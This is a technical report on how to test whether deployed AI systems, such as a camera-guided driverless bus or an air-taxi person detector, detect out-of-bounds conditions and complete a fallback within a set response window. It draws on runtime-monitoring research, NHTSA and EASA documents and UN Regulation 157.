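# Testing whether deployed AI systems detect and respond to out-of-bounds inputs within a set time

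## What the test measures

The test measures how long a deployed AI system takes to reach a safe state after conditions move outside the limits it was designed for. A system in regular use will eventually meet such conditions, as when a driving system runs into thick fog or a customer-service chatbot is asked about drug doses. Safety engineers therefore specify the conditions a system is for, add a component that checks whether they still hold, and decide what the system must do when they don't. To test these safeguards, testers give the deployed system an input outside the limits and start timing when the limit is crossed.

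A driverless bus steers by cameras alone. Its *operational design domain*, the written conditions in which its makers designed it to work, requires visibility of at least 150 metres. The bus is travelling along a motorway at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, when it enters a fog bank. Timing starts when visibility drops below 150 metres. A *runtime monitor*, a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm when a limit is crossed, estimates visibility from the camera picture. It raises its alarm after 1.2 seconds, which is the *detection delay*. The control software needs another 0.3 seconds to select a *fallback*, which is whatever the system does instead of its normal task after an alarm. Here the fallback is to brake and stop on the hard shoulder. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 8.3 seconds, so the bus stops 9.8 seconds after the crossing. It has travelled 142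 metres, which is within the distance its cameras could see when timing started.

Suppose the engineers had set a *response window* of 10 seconds, the longest time allowed from the crossing of a limit to the completion of the required response. The bus then met it with 0.2 seconds to spare. Detection took up little of the window, but the bus was at full speed while it happened. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate that a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 28 metres if detection takes one second, and 2.8 metres if it takes a tenth of a second. They treat accuracy and response time as separate requirements, since even a very accurate detector is useless if it is too slow for the vehicle.

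In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an engineering analysis of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver-assistance system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla had added software to detect a degraded camera view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is examining whether the system can detect the degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". Because the driver has to take over, the time available must also cover the driver's reaction. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent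 in July, asks Tesla for each interval: from the obscurity coming into view to its recognition, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the driver alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

### Out of bounds and out of distribution

The bus crossed a written limit, but much of the research on unfamiliar inputs concerns a different boundary, the edge of the training data. An *out-of-distribution input* is statistically unlike the data the model learned from. An *out-of-bounds input* is an input or condition outside the limits written down for the system's use, whether or not the model has seen similar ones. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two and point out that, in theory, neither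 implies the other, so an input can be one, both or neither.

| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the written limits** | A marked runway in clear daylight, seen from a normal approach | A rare European road sign, for a car built for Europe |
| **Outside the written limits** | A runway seen from an angle that the limits exclude but the training images include | A Chinese road sign, for the same car |

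The two road signs come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of the field. The rare sign is novel but permitted, so the car has to cope with it even though the model may have learned it badly from a handful of images. Hodge and colleagues also warn against equating "out of distribution" with "unsafe", because a system can handle something new well.

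A less obvious case is an image that resembles the training data but falls outside the system's permitted limits. This problem arose in practice when Dario and colleagues worked with a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images, made to train systems that land aircraft by camera. They set limits on the aircraft's position and attitude during the approach and checked every image against them. Only 7,868 images complied, and they removed the rest, about 36% of the set, before training. If they had left those images in, a detector that compares new images with the training data would have been unlikely to flag similar approaches, even though the system was not permitted to fly them.

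A timed test needs a written limit, because the testers have to know beforehand which inputs call for a response and when the clock starts. Statistical unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and machine learning has no well-defined notion of it, according to *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025). *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports that detection rates are poor in light fog because pictures taken in it differ so little from ordinary ones. As fog thickens, there is no natural instant at which the picture becomes unfamiliar. If the written limit is 150 metres of visibility, the clock starts when visibility drops below that distance, and two testers with a visibility meter should agree on that moment to within the meter's error.

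### Why accuracy on a test set does not answer the question

Even a good model is often confident on out-of-bounds inputs, so its confidence can't replace a monitor. This is partly because of how confidence is calculated. A typical classifier converts raw scores into shares that add up to one. With four possible answers and raw scores of 5, 2, 2 and 2, the standard formula (raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total) gives the first answer a share of 87%. Scores of −5, −8, −8 and −8 also give 87%, because only the differences between scores matter. This figure measures how far the first answer leads the other three, and the lead can be large even when the evidence for all four is poor. Training reduces confident mistakes on the training data, but it doesn't ensure sensible scores for inputs far from that data.

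Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 1,000 photographs overlaid with synthetic fog of known density. The models had to identify a boxed object from four options. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, accuracy had fallen to chance, but four of the five models still had an average confidence between 0.68 and 0.84. The fifth model's confidence did follow its accuracy, though it was under-confident throughout. When the researchers added an option stating that the image was too unclear to decide, how often the models chose it tracked the loss of accuracy fairly well. The added option therefore provided some usable signal that the ordinary confidence score did not.

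The same experiment shows how a test set can miss the problem. Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. The fog images in a widely used robustness benchmark, graded from 1 to 5, corresponded to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, and on those the models stayed within five percentage points of their clear-weather accuracy. A team that relied on the benchmark would have reported that the system copes with fog. The distances depend on an estimated depth scale, and the models had two to five billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the numbers should not be applied to other systems. But any team could make the same mistake of testing only in fog too light to make its model fail.

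*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related case from aircraft landing, in which inputs look like perfectly valid images and produce a numerically confident output, although the internal features the model normally bases its answer on are absent. An accuracy score is an average over the images in the test set and includes no timing, so it doesn't show whether the whole system would have recognised such an input, or how soon.

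### The claim under test

What a live test tries to establish is a claim with four quantities in it: when an input of a named kind arrives, the system completes the required response within W seconds, with probability at least p, at a tolerable false alarm rate. The *false alarm rate* is how often the monitor raises an alarm on acceptable inputs, per input or per hour. If T is the time from the crossing to the completed response, K the kind of input and f the highest acceptable false alarm rate, the claim reads

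P(T ≤ W | K) ≥ p, with false alarms at a rate of at most f.

For the bus, the claim might be that when visibility falls below 150 metres, the bus is stopped on the hard shoulder within 10 seconds in at least 99% of cases, and that it raises a false alarm at most once in 1,000 hours of driving. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, give a formal version for the alarm alone. They credit a detector only if it raises the alarm within a fixed number of observations after a change, and they require a minimum average time between the start of monitoring and a false alarm. The claim for a deployed system is wider because the time limit also covers completing the fallback.

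The claim is testable only if it names the kind of input, because nobody can draw a fair sample from "everything outside the limits". Success with one kind is also weak evidence of success with another. Dario and colleagues ran a simple image-statistics detector on artificially degraded runway pictures. It caught every picture that the landing model got wrong under medium defocus blur, but only about 16% of them under medium frosted blur. "Blur" is therefore too broad a category, and the fog benchmark shows that "fog" is too, unless the claim specifies a visibility in metres. Pooling results across kinds of input hides poor performance on one of them. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a limit of 20% missed objects for a camera detector, but with one confidence threshold for all weathers it missed 25% in fog.

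Without the time limit W, a system would pass the test as long as it eventually responded, even if its alert reached the driver just before the collision. An average delay can't replace W because it can hide late responses. For example, nine responses of 6 seconds and one of 40 average 9.4 seconds, which is under a 10-second limit even though one response in ten exceeded it. For this reason, *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends that safety-critical systems use the probability of detection within a fixed interval instead of the average delay. The statistics don't determine the length of that interval, and *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) leaves the choice to the user because it depends on the problem.

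If the claim doesn't specify p, it can mean that the system sometimes responds in time, which a single success proves, or that it always does, which no finite number of trials can prove. How high p must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. Hodge and colleagues note that a system that performs correctly 99% of the time may still be unsafe if the remaining 1% leads to serious hazards.

The false alarm rate is the easiest measure to forget, but without it, a system that always stops would pass the test. In the runway pictures with medium defocus blur, the detector left no hazard because it rejected every picture, including the 58% that the landing model had read correctly. Taylor and colleagues found that the false alarm rate varied widely even at a fixed level of safety. With missed objects held to 20%, their detector produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending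 on weather and light. Those were false sightings of objects, not false reports of a crossed limit, but the trade-off is the same. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a miss rate quoted without a false alarm rate. Hodge and colleagues want the requirement to state both, as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%.

The unit used for the false alarm rate also matters. For a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, or 72,000 an hour, one false alarm per 10,000 pictures means about seven needless stops an hour if each one stops the bus. Whether an alarm counts as false depends on the written limits. In the heaviest fog, the detector that Dario and colleagues tested rejected 94% of the pictures that the landing model had read correctly. Their limits exclude fog, so by those limits the rejections were right.

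### The four outcomes of a trial

A *live test* is a planned trial on the deployed system, in its real setting, with inputs whose correct handling the testers know beforehand. Waiting for real fog is slow, so testers may place an *injected input*, an out-of-bounds input that they deliberately put into the live stream, for example by adding fog to the camera feed. *Red-teaming*, the search by people or machines for inputs that make a system fail, usually takes place before release and can suggest what to inject. Each trial ends in one of four ways, here with the bus and its 10-second window:

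- *In time.* The alarm comes after 1.2 seconds and the bus is standing on the hard shoulder after 9.8.
- *Late.* The alarm comes after 3 seconds. The right fallback follows, but the bus needs 11.6 seconds and 187 metres, which takes it 37 metres beyond what its cameras could see at the crossing.
- *Missed.* No alarm comes. The bus drives on at full speed and has covered 250 metres when the window closes.
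- *Detected but wrongly handled.* The alarm comes after 1.2 seconds, and the bus brakes to a halt in the traffic lane, or passes control to a remote operator whose desk is empty.

Only the first counts towards p. The other three need separate entries because they require different repairs. A late response may need a faster detector or harder braking, and a miss needs a detector that responds to this kind of input. In the last case, the detector works and the fault is in a later stage. The crashes that NHTSA reviewed include both undetected conditions and alerts that came too late for the driver to react. Investigators need a time stamp for each stage to tell these cases apart, which is why the July letter is so detailed.

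Misses are also why the test uses inputs with known answers. Taylor and colleagues note that a miss by their object detector leaves no trace at run time. Similarly, if a bus fails to detect fog, its alarm log looks the same as if there had been none. To count the miss, a tester has to know that fog was present and when it began.

Some apparent successes may not be responses to the out-of-bounds input. The bus may have stopped within 10 seconds because the traffic ahead had stopped, or its alarm may have been sounding since before the fog. Tajer and Heydari handle the second case by computing the probability of success only over runs with no alarm before the change. A live test can likewise discard trials in which an alarm was already active when the input arrived, and count that earlier alarm as false if conditions were within the limits when it began.

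## Writing down the bounds

An intended use usually starts as a phrase that a monitor cannot check, such as "inspects welds on the production line". Engineers have to list the quantities that affect the system's performance and set a permitted range for each. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, describes a model that looks for welding defects in photographs. Experts limited the brightness of the image, the rotation of the part in it (between −30° and +30°) and the part's displacement (up to 5 millimetres). A program can compare each photograph with these ranges and reject any that falls outside them.

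Separate ranges are easy to check, but the safe value of one quantity can depend on another. With the same 1.5-second delay and the same braking as in the fog bank, the driverless bus needs 1.5v + v²/6 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. That is 71 metres at 60 km/h, 142 metres at 90 km/h and 201 metres at 110 km/h. A fixed minimum visibility of 150 metres would stop the bus needlessly in light fog at 60 km/h, and at 110 km/h it would let the bus drive when it can't stop within the distance its cameras can see. A better limit would set the minimum visibility according to speed.

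*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses "taxonomy" for the list of parameters and their ranges, and "ontology" for the relations between parameters. One of its examples is an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the weather and the visibility. According to the paper, relations that involve processes as complex as weather are almost impossible to define beforehand.

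Engineers can instead derive the boundary from records of acceptable operation. Drawing the tightest convex shape around the records is simple but can let in too much. If a drone has flown slowly at every height and fast only at the greatest height, a convex boundary also admits half speed at half height, which nobody has tried. Christensen and colleagues avoid this by giving each record its own small region. A new condition x gets a closeness score for each record i,

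αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ²/2),

where dᵢ is its distance from the record, measured in units of a length scale chosen for that record. The overall score is α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)), and x is within bounds if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the records are flights at 30 and 40 metres and the length scale is 5 metres. An altitude of 35 metres scores 0.61 for each record and 0.85 overall, while 50 metres scores only 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the first altitude is in and the second is out.

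The method sets the threshold using records held back for this purpose and a documented limit on the share of acceptable conditions it may wrongly exclude. With 999 such records and a limit of 1%, the usual calculation sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a condition that engineers know to be unacceptable still scores too high, the method shrinks the regions that contribute most to its score until the condition falls out of bounds. The resulting boundary is definite, but it depends on the recorded data, so a condition that nobody recorded is out of bounds even if the system could handle it.

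### Limits for the aircraft and limits for the model

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses *operational domain* for the conditions that apply to the whole AI-based system and *operational design domain* for those that apply to the learned component alone. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Anyone reading documents from both industries has to check which meaning applies.

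The component's limits need more detail than the system's because developers also use them to decide which training data to collect. EASA's definition covers the range of each parameter, the distribution of values within that range and the dependencies between parameters. The distribution matters because almost all the training images for a model permitted to work from 20 to 50 metres may have been taken at 40. EASA prescribes no method for deriving one set of limits from the other. Werner and colleagues propose starting with written scenarios of use, including some in which the system is outside its intended conditions and has to fall back. These fallback scenarios are obvious candidates for a live test.

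### The DLR flight tests

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, applied EASA's distinction in flight tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Their scenario is an air taxi about to land on a pad. A neural network looks for people in the picture from a downward-facing camera, and the landing must not begin if anyone is on the pad. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins for the people. The team set these limits:

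| | Whole aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| **Speed** | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| **Camera angle** | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| **Area** | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping geofences on the airfield |
| **Light and weather** | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

The detector's limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. People cover fewer pixels when the camera is higher, speed can blur the picture, and a tilted camera changes how a person looks. The *geofences*, virtual boundaries on a map, keep the drone over the plain surface of the airfield and away from trees, streets and cars. A descending air taxi leaves the detector's limits at 20 metres, so a pilot or another sensor has to watch the pad for the rest of the landing.

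A second set of limits concerns the picture itself. The team computed four measures for each image, all between 0 and 1:

- *Brightness* is the average grey value.
- *Saturation* is the average strength of colour, which can be low in haze.
- *Entropy* measures how widely the grey values are spread, as a substitute for contrast. It is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, divided by its maximum of 8.
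- *Edges* is the share of pixels that remain bright after a filter that picks out abrupt changes.

Entropy is an imperfect substitute for contrast. An image that is half pure black and half pure white has the strongest possible contrast, but its entropy is only 1/8 of the maximum.

Each measure can have both a fixed limit and a limit taken from the training images. The fixed limit removes images that are too dark or too blurred for almost any model. To set the training-based limit, Torens and colleagues fit a curve to the values in the training set and cut it off where too few images remain to justify trust in the model. Retraining on new images would change this cut-off but not the fixed limit.

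If each of the four measures is checked separately and rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they can reject up to 4%. Separate checks can also miss an odd combination of ordinary values. The team therefore used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an image lies from the training average while allowing for correlations between the measures. Suppose brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.8. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.6. If it is 1.5 above in brightness and 1.5 below in saturation, the distance is 4.7.

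The team flew the drone twelve times in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. On six flights they deliberately broke the detector's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or at 15 metres per second, or by tilting the camera by 45°. The planned settings for all six were within the aircraft's limits. On the last flight, the altitude, speed and angle were acceptable, but three layers of transparent tape over the lens blurred the picture.

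The altitude monitor subtracted the ground height on a terrain map from the satellite-navigation altitude and compared the result with 20 and 50 metres. The speed and angle monitors also compared a sensor reading with fixed numbers. Torens and colleagues report no alarm counts or detection delays for these three monitors. The geofence monitor correctly tracked the drone through all four areas and back to the first. A related monitor checked whether the drone stayed in a corridor around its planned route and timed each leg. The drone left the corridor only after the last waypoint, on its way home. It reached Waypoint 4 too late and never came close enough to Waypoint 9 to reset the timer, but it reached the others in time.

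Only the edge measure separated the blurred flight from the rest, as brightness, saturation and entropy were similar with and without the tape. The highest edge value with the tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1, so any threshold between the two would have worked. The gap is wide because the blur was heavy, and a slightly dirty lens might well give a value in between.

The team hand-labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins, to measure how the flight limits affected the detector's accuracy. Across all the images, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images taken within the altitude, speed and angle limits, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

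That is a large improvement, but the team deliberately broke a limit on half the flights, so 51% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The figures also don't show that the limits are in the right place. The planned altitudes were 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 80 metres, so any ceiling between 40 and 80 would have sorted the flights the same way. Finding the true ceiling would take flights at 50, 60 and 70 metres. The team applied the limits to recorded images after landing, and the monitors weren't connected to the autopilot, so the results don't cover the fallback.

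### Choosing where a limit goes

Tighter limits leave the model with easier inputs but interrupt it more often. Torens and colleagues describe this trade-off for the image cut-off, and its effect depends on what the system does when it rejects an image. Their detector processes up to 15 images a second, or 900 in a one-minute approach. A cut-off that rejects 1% of acceptable images would discard about nine of them, which hardly matters if the system waits for the next image. If a single rejection aborts the landing, and rejections are independent, only about one approach in 8,500 would succeed. Real rejections tend to cluster, so more approaches would succeed than that, but the cut-off would still be unusable with that fallback.

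A team that can't accept the interruptions has options besides loosening the limit. It can improve the model so that it works in a wider range of conditions, or provide a fallback that does nearly the same job. It can also stop using the system where it often goes out of bounds.

Some important conditions have no sensor to measure them. The DLR limits for the aircraft include good weather, which none of the monitors measured directly. Engineers can sometimes measure a substitute, as the DLR team did by using location to control the background of the picture. The substitute can fail without triggering an alarm, for instance if someone parks a row of cars inside the geofence. Engineers can also rely on a procedure, such as checking the forecast before take-off, but no alarm sounds if the forecast is wrong. Dario and colleagues note that camera systems often have no straightforward alternative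 to a neural network for working out what is in the scene. The bus has this problem when it estimates visibility from the same cameras that the fog impairs. Chatbots' limits mostly concern topics and permissions, so there is no physical quantity to measure.

Even with a good sensor, the alarm should come before the model stops being reliable. The margin has to cover the measurement error and whatever change can happen before the response is complete:

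margin = measurement error + rate of change × time for detection and response.

Suppose a detector is reliable from 20 to 50 metres, the altitude reading can be wrong by 2 metres, and the drone climbs or descends at 2 metres per second. If detection and response take 3 seconds, the margin is 8 metres. The alarms then have to be set at 28 and 42 metres, and the band in which the drone can fly without triggering one shrinks from 30 metres to 14. If the fallback is a pilot who needs 10 seconds, the margin becomes 22 metres at each end and no band is left. The engineers would have to slow the drone's climb and descent, find a faster fallback or extend the range in which the detector works.

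Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels, so that a pilot has time to prepare before the system leaves its limits completely. Their geofence monitor had an intermediate level for flight close to a boundary. If a monitor has more than one level, testers must write down which one starts the clock. If timing starts at 50 metres, an alarm at 42 metres has a negative detection delay because it comes before the clock starts.

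### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, is not binding. It lists objectives for companies seeking approval for a system, and Torens and colleagues describe several that concern these limits. The company should define the parameters of the learned component's operational design domain and trace them to the limits of the whole system (objective DA-03). Its requirements for the component should include monitoring those limits and detecting out-of-distribution inputs (DA-02). The system should be able to check that its inputs stay within bounds "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution" (EXP-05), which corresponds to the DLR team's use of both fixed and training-based limits. It should also record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards (EXP-09) and tell the user about unsafe operating conditions "in a timely manner"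 (EXP-19). None of these objectives gives a time in seconds or a maximum false alarm rate.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes formal specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's summary covers the proposal's purpose and scope, and includes no specific requirement for monitoring operating limits. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice was due in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include this second notice in the recent work it described to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in a paper for a September conference. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of the operational domain lie and how the company will detect data drift and declining performance after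 deployment, among other questions.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft of the Concept Paper's next version, Proposed Issue 03, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. In the DLR design, the fallback is to hand control to a human pilot. A system with no human available would need a different fallback, and its alarm margins would have to allow for the time that fallback takes.

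### Recognising bad bounds

Engineers can find poorly chosen limits by comparing the monitor's alarms with the model's actual errors. A limit may be too tight if the monitor raises alarms when the model makes no errors, and too loose or missing if the model makes errors that trigger no alarm. Some mismatch is normal because, as Dario and colleagues point out, a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. They use the term *out-of-model-scope* for inputs on which a particular model performs unacceptably, regardless of the written limits or the training data. In the DLR tests, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins in images within the flight limits, and the altitude, speed and angle monitors would not raise an alarm for those errors.

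Suppose a drone operator labels 10,000 images by hand, of which 9,000 are within bounds and 1,000 caused an alarm. The detector was wrong on 360 of the images within bounds, or 4%. Of the images that caused an alarm, 400 did so only because the drone was flying at 10 to 12 metres per second, and the detector was wrong on 16 of those, also 4%. The speed limit appears too tight, and the operator could consider raising it from 10 to 12 metres per second.

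The 900 images taken when the sun was low and shadows were long account for 240 of the 360 errors within bounds. The error rate is 27% on those images and 1.5% on the other 8,100. The written limits don't include a minimum sun height, though software can calculate the sun's height from the time and place without a sensor. Adding this limit would lower the error rate within bounds to 1.5%, and the 4% rate at higher speed would no longer look harmless, unless low sun explains those errors too. Operators should therefore look for missing limits before they relax existing ones.

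An alarm can be correct even when the system has made no error. A geofence, for example, may keep the drone away from people as well as from confusing backgrounds, so the detector's accuracy is no reason to relax it. Moving a limit changes which inputs require a response, so live tests against the old limit can't simply carry over to the new one.

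## Setting the response window

The response window depends on how soon harm could follow once conditions pass a limit. Engineers estimate that time first, then check whether the system can detect the problem and finish responding within it. If it can't, they have to make it respond faster or change how it operates, for example by running it at a lower speed. If they set the window to whatever the system already achieves, the test won't show whether it responds soon enough to prevent harm.

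### The time until harm

Safety engineers have two standard terms for the time available to respond to a fault. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses *process safety time*, which is the time from a failure that could lead to a hazardous event to the deadline for completing the protective action. For example, if a valve sticks open while a tank is filling at 10 litres a second, and the tank has room for another 600 litres, something has to stop the flow within 60 seconds to prevent an overflow. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, uses *fault tolerant time interval*, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

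Both terms lead to the same budget:

sensing + detection + decision + action ≤ time until harm.

Sensing is the time it takes for a change in the world to reach the computer as data, and detection is the time the monitor then takes to raise an alarm. Together they make up the detection delay. Decision is choosing a fallback, and action is carrying it out.

The hazard for the driverless bus in the fog might be a stationary lorry just beyond the 150 metres that the cameras can see when visibility crosses the limit. At 25 metres per second, a bus that does nothing hits the lorry after 6 seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, calls this the *time to collision* and defines it as the distance divided by the relative speed, assuming that speeds don't change. The bus in the earlier example took 9.8 seconds to stop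 and was safe, because a braking bus takes longer to reach the lorry. A test that required it to stop within 6 seconds would wrongly fail it.

In this case it is easier to do the budget in metres. Braking from 25 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared takes 104 metres. That leaves 46 metres, or 1.8 seconds at full speed, for everything that happens before the brakes act. Braking then lasts 8.3 seconds, so the latest safe standstill comes about 10.2 seconds after the crossing. Rounding down gives the 10-second window, with about 4 metres to spare. If taking and transferring a picture accounts for 0.1 seconds of the detection delay, the bus spends its budget like this:

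| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing** | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| **Detection** | 1.1 s | 27.5 m |
| **Decision** | 0.3 s | 7.5 m |
| **Action (braking)** | 8.3 s | 104 m |
| **Total** | 9.8 s | 142 m |

The 10-second window is valid only for this rate of braking. A bus that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds to stop, so it could drive on at full speed for 5 seconds and still meet the 10-second deadline, but it would travel 187 metres and hit the lorry. The engineers therefore need a second deadline, such as starting to brake within 1.6 seconds of the crossing. A time limit on the complete response is enough by itself only when the action doesn't change how soon harm occurs.

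### When nothing has failed

Both standard terms start from a fault or failure, but an out-of-bounds input can arrive while every part of the system is working. The European Commission regulation uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without a system fault, such as fog, low sun or a missed detection. The required response may be the same in both cases. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), a glossary entry that follows the technical specification ISO/TS 14812, defines fallback as a response either to a system failure or to a violation of the operational design domain. Engineers can therefore use the same time budget and start it when conditions cross the limit, but they have to estimate some of its terms differently.

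Detection time is harder to predict. If a computer tests its memory every 100 milliseconds, its designers know roughly how long a memory fault can go unnoticed, at most. But a camera in fog passes its self-tests because it is working correctly, and comparing it with a second, identical camera won't reveal a problem because both produce the same foggy image. Engineers therefore have to measure detection time in trials with out-of-bounds inputs. Those trials give a range of times and probably some misses, with no guaranteed maximum.

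The time until harm is also less definite. With the valve stuck open, the tank will overflow every time, whereas fog leads to a collision only if something is in the way. Engineers have to choose which hazard the window should cover, and a more extreme hazard may leave no time to respond. A car coming the wrong way down the motorway at 25 metres per second would meet the bus after 3 seconds, and stopping the bus wouldn't prevent the crash. The safety documents should state that the 10-second window is for a stationary obstacle.

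Out-of-bounds conditions can be far more common than faults. Suppose an operator has 200 buses and each one drives into fog 50 times a year. If the buses respond in time on 99% of those occasions, the fleet will still have 100 late or missed responses a year. Most will do no harm, but only because the road ahead happens to be clear.

Because nothing has failed, the fallback can normally use the whole vehicle, including its full braking power. Some conditions, however, impair the fallback as well as the model. If the road is icy and the bus can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 208 metres. With 150 metres of visibility, even instant detection would not make that safe, so the bus has to slow down before it reaches the fog.

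### When the clock starts

Testers could start timing when conditions cross the limit, when the system receives the first out-of-bounds input or when the monitor raises its alarm. Suppose a second bus gets a visibility reading from a roadside station every 30 seconds instead of estimating visibility itself. Visibility drops below 150 metres, the next reading arrives 20 seconds later, and the monitor raises its alarm a second after that. The bus then takes the usual 0.3 seconds to choose its fallback and 8.3 seconds to brake. Its response time is 29.6 seconds measured from the drop in visibility, 9.6 seconds from the reading and 8.6 seconds from the alarm.

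| Clock starts when | Measured response | Result with a 10-second window |
|---|---|---|
| **Visibility crosses the limit** | 29.6 s | Fail |
| **The reading arrives** | 9.6 s | Pass |
| **The monitor raises its alarm** | 8.6 s | Pass |

The bus has travelled 637 metres since visibility dropped, so only the first result reflects the danger.

Timing from the alarm is the worst choice because it leaves out the whole detection delay. An alarm that came five minutes late would give the same 8.6 seconds. If the monitor misses the fog, the clock never starts, so the most serious failures don't appear in the results. The interval from alarm to standstill is still useful to the fallback's designers, as long as nobody reports it as the response time.

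Timing from receipt makes sense if the input doesn't exist for the system any earlier, as with a question typed to a chatbot. For a physical condition, it leaves out delays in sensors and data links. Tests that add artificial fog to a camera feed also miss the camera's delay, because the altered images enter the system after the camera. Testers then have to measure that delay separately and add it to the result.

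### Worst cases and percentiles

The window has to apply to the slowest responses, because an average can hide late ones. For some stages, engineers can establish a worst case, for example when a program runs on a fixed schedule or a valve has a known closing time. Detection by a learned model and takeover by a person rarely have a firm maximum, and the person may have to deal with other requests first. For these stages, engineers can specify a high percentile, such as a time that 99% or 99.9% of responses do not exceed.

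This can change which detector they should choose. If the bus has to begin braking within 1.6 seconds and the decision takes 0.3, detection can take at most 1.3 seconds. Suppose one detector averages 0.8 seconds but exceeds 1.3 in 3% of trials, while another averages 1.1 seconds but exceeds 1.3 in only 0.5%. The second detector is the better choice for this bus, even though it is slower on average.

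Giving every stage a 99% target doesn't guarantee that 99% of responses will be on time. As with the four image checks in the DLR tests, if four stages each exceed their share of the time in 1% of trials, up to 4% of responses could be late. To guarantee 99% overall, engineers have to keep the four overrun rates to a total of 1%. They might allow 0.7% for detection, the hardest stage to control, and 0.1% for each of the others. This limit works whether or not the delays are related, but it can be stricter than necessary because a fast stage often makes up for a slow one. Engineers can avoid the problem by timing the whole chain.

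### Handing control to a driver: UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives numbers for part of this chain. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a vehicle within its lane and control its speed, at up to 130 km/h. The roads must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or other separation between the two directions of traffic. The system drives, but the driver must be available to take over. The Council of the EU listed this regulation among those up for possible amendment in June 2026, so the details here describe the 2023 text.

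In the regulation, an "unplanned event" is a situation that is unknown in advance but likely to happen at some point, and that requires the driver to take over. Examples include bad weather, roadworks and missing lane markings, which would often be out-of-bounds conditions in this report's sense. The system must issue a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take control, "upon detection" of the event. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must escalate the warning after 4 seconds at the latest by adding a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.

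If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings the vehicle to a standstill. It may start this no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, and it should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the sequence looks like this if the vehicle keeps its speed until the manoeuvre begins:

| | Time since the demand | Distance since the demand |
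|---|---|---|
| **Latest escalation of the warning** | 4 s | 144 m |
| **Earliest start of the manoeuvre** | 10 s | 361 m |
| **Standstill** | 19 s | 524 m |

The last 163 metres are the braking distance, 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4). More gentle braking would make it longer.

The 10 seconds are a minimum, meant to give a driver who has been reading or watching a film time to look up and take the wheel. A manufacturer can allow longer, and the clause sets no latest time for starting the manoeuvre. The 10 seconds therefore cannot serve as a response window, which is a maximum.

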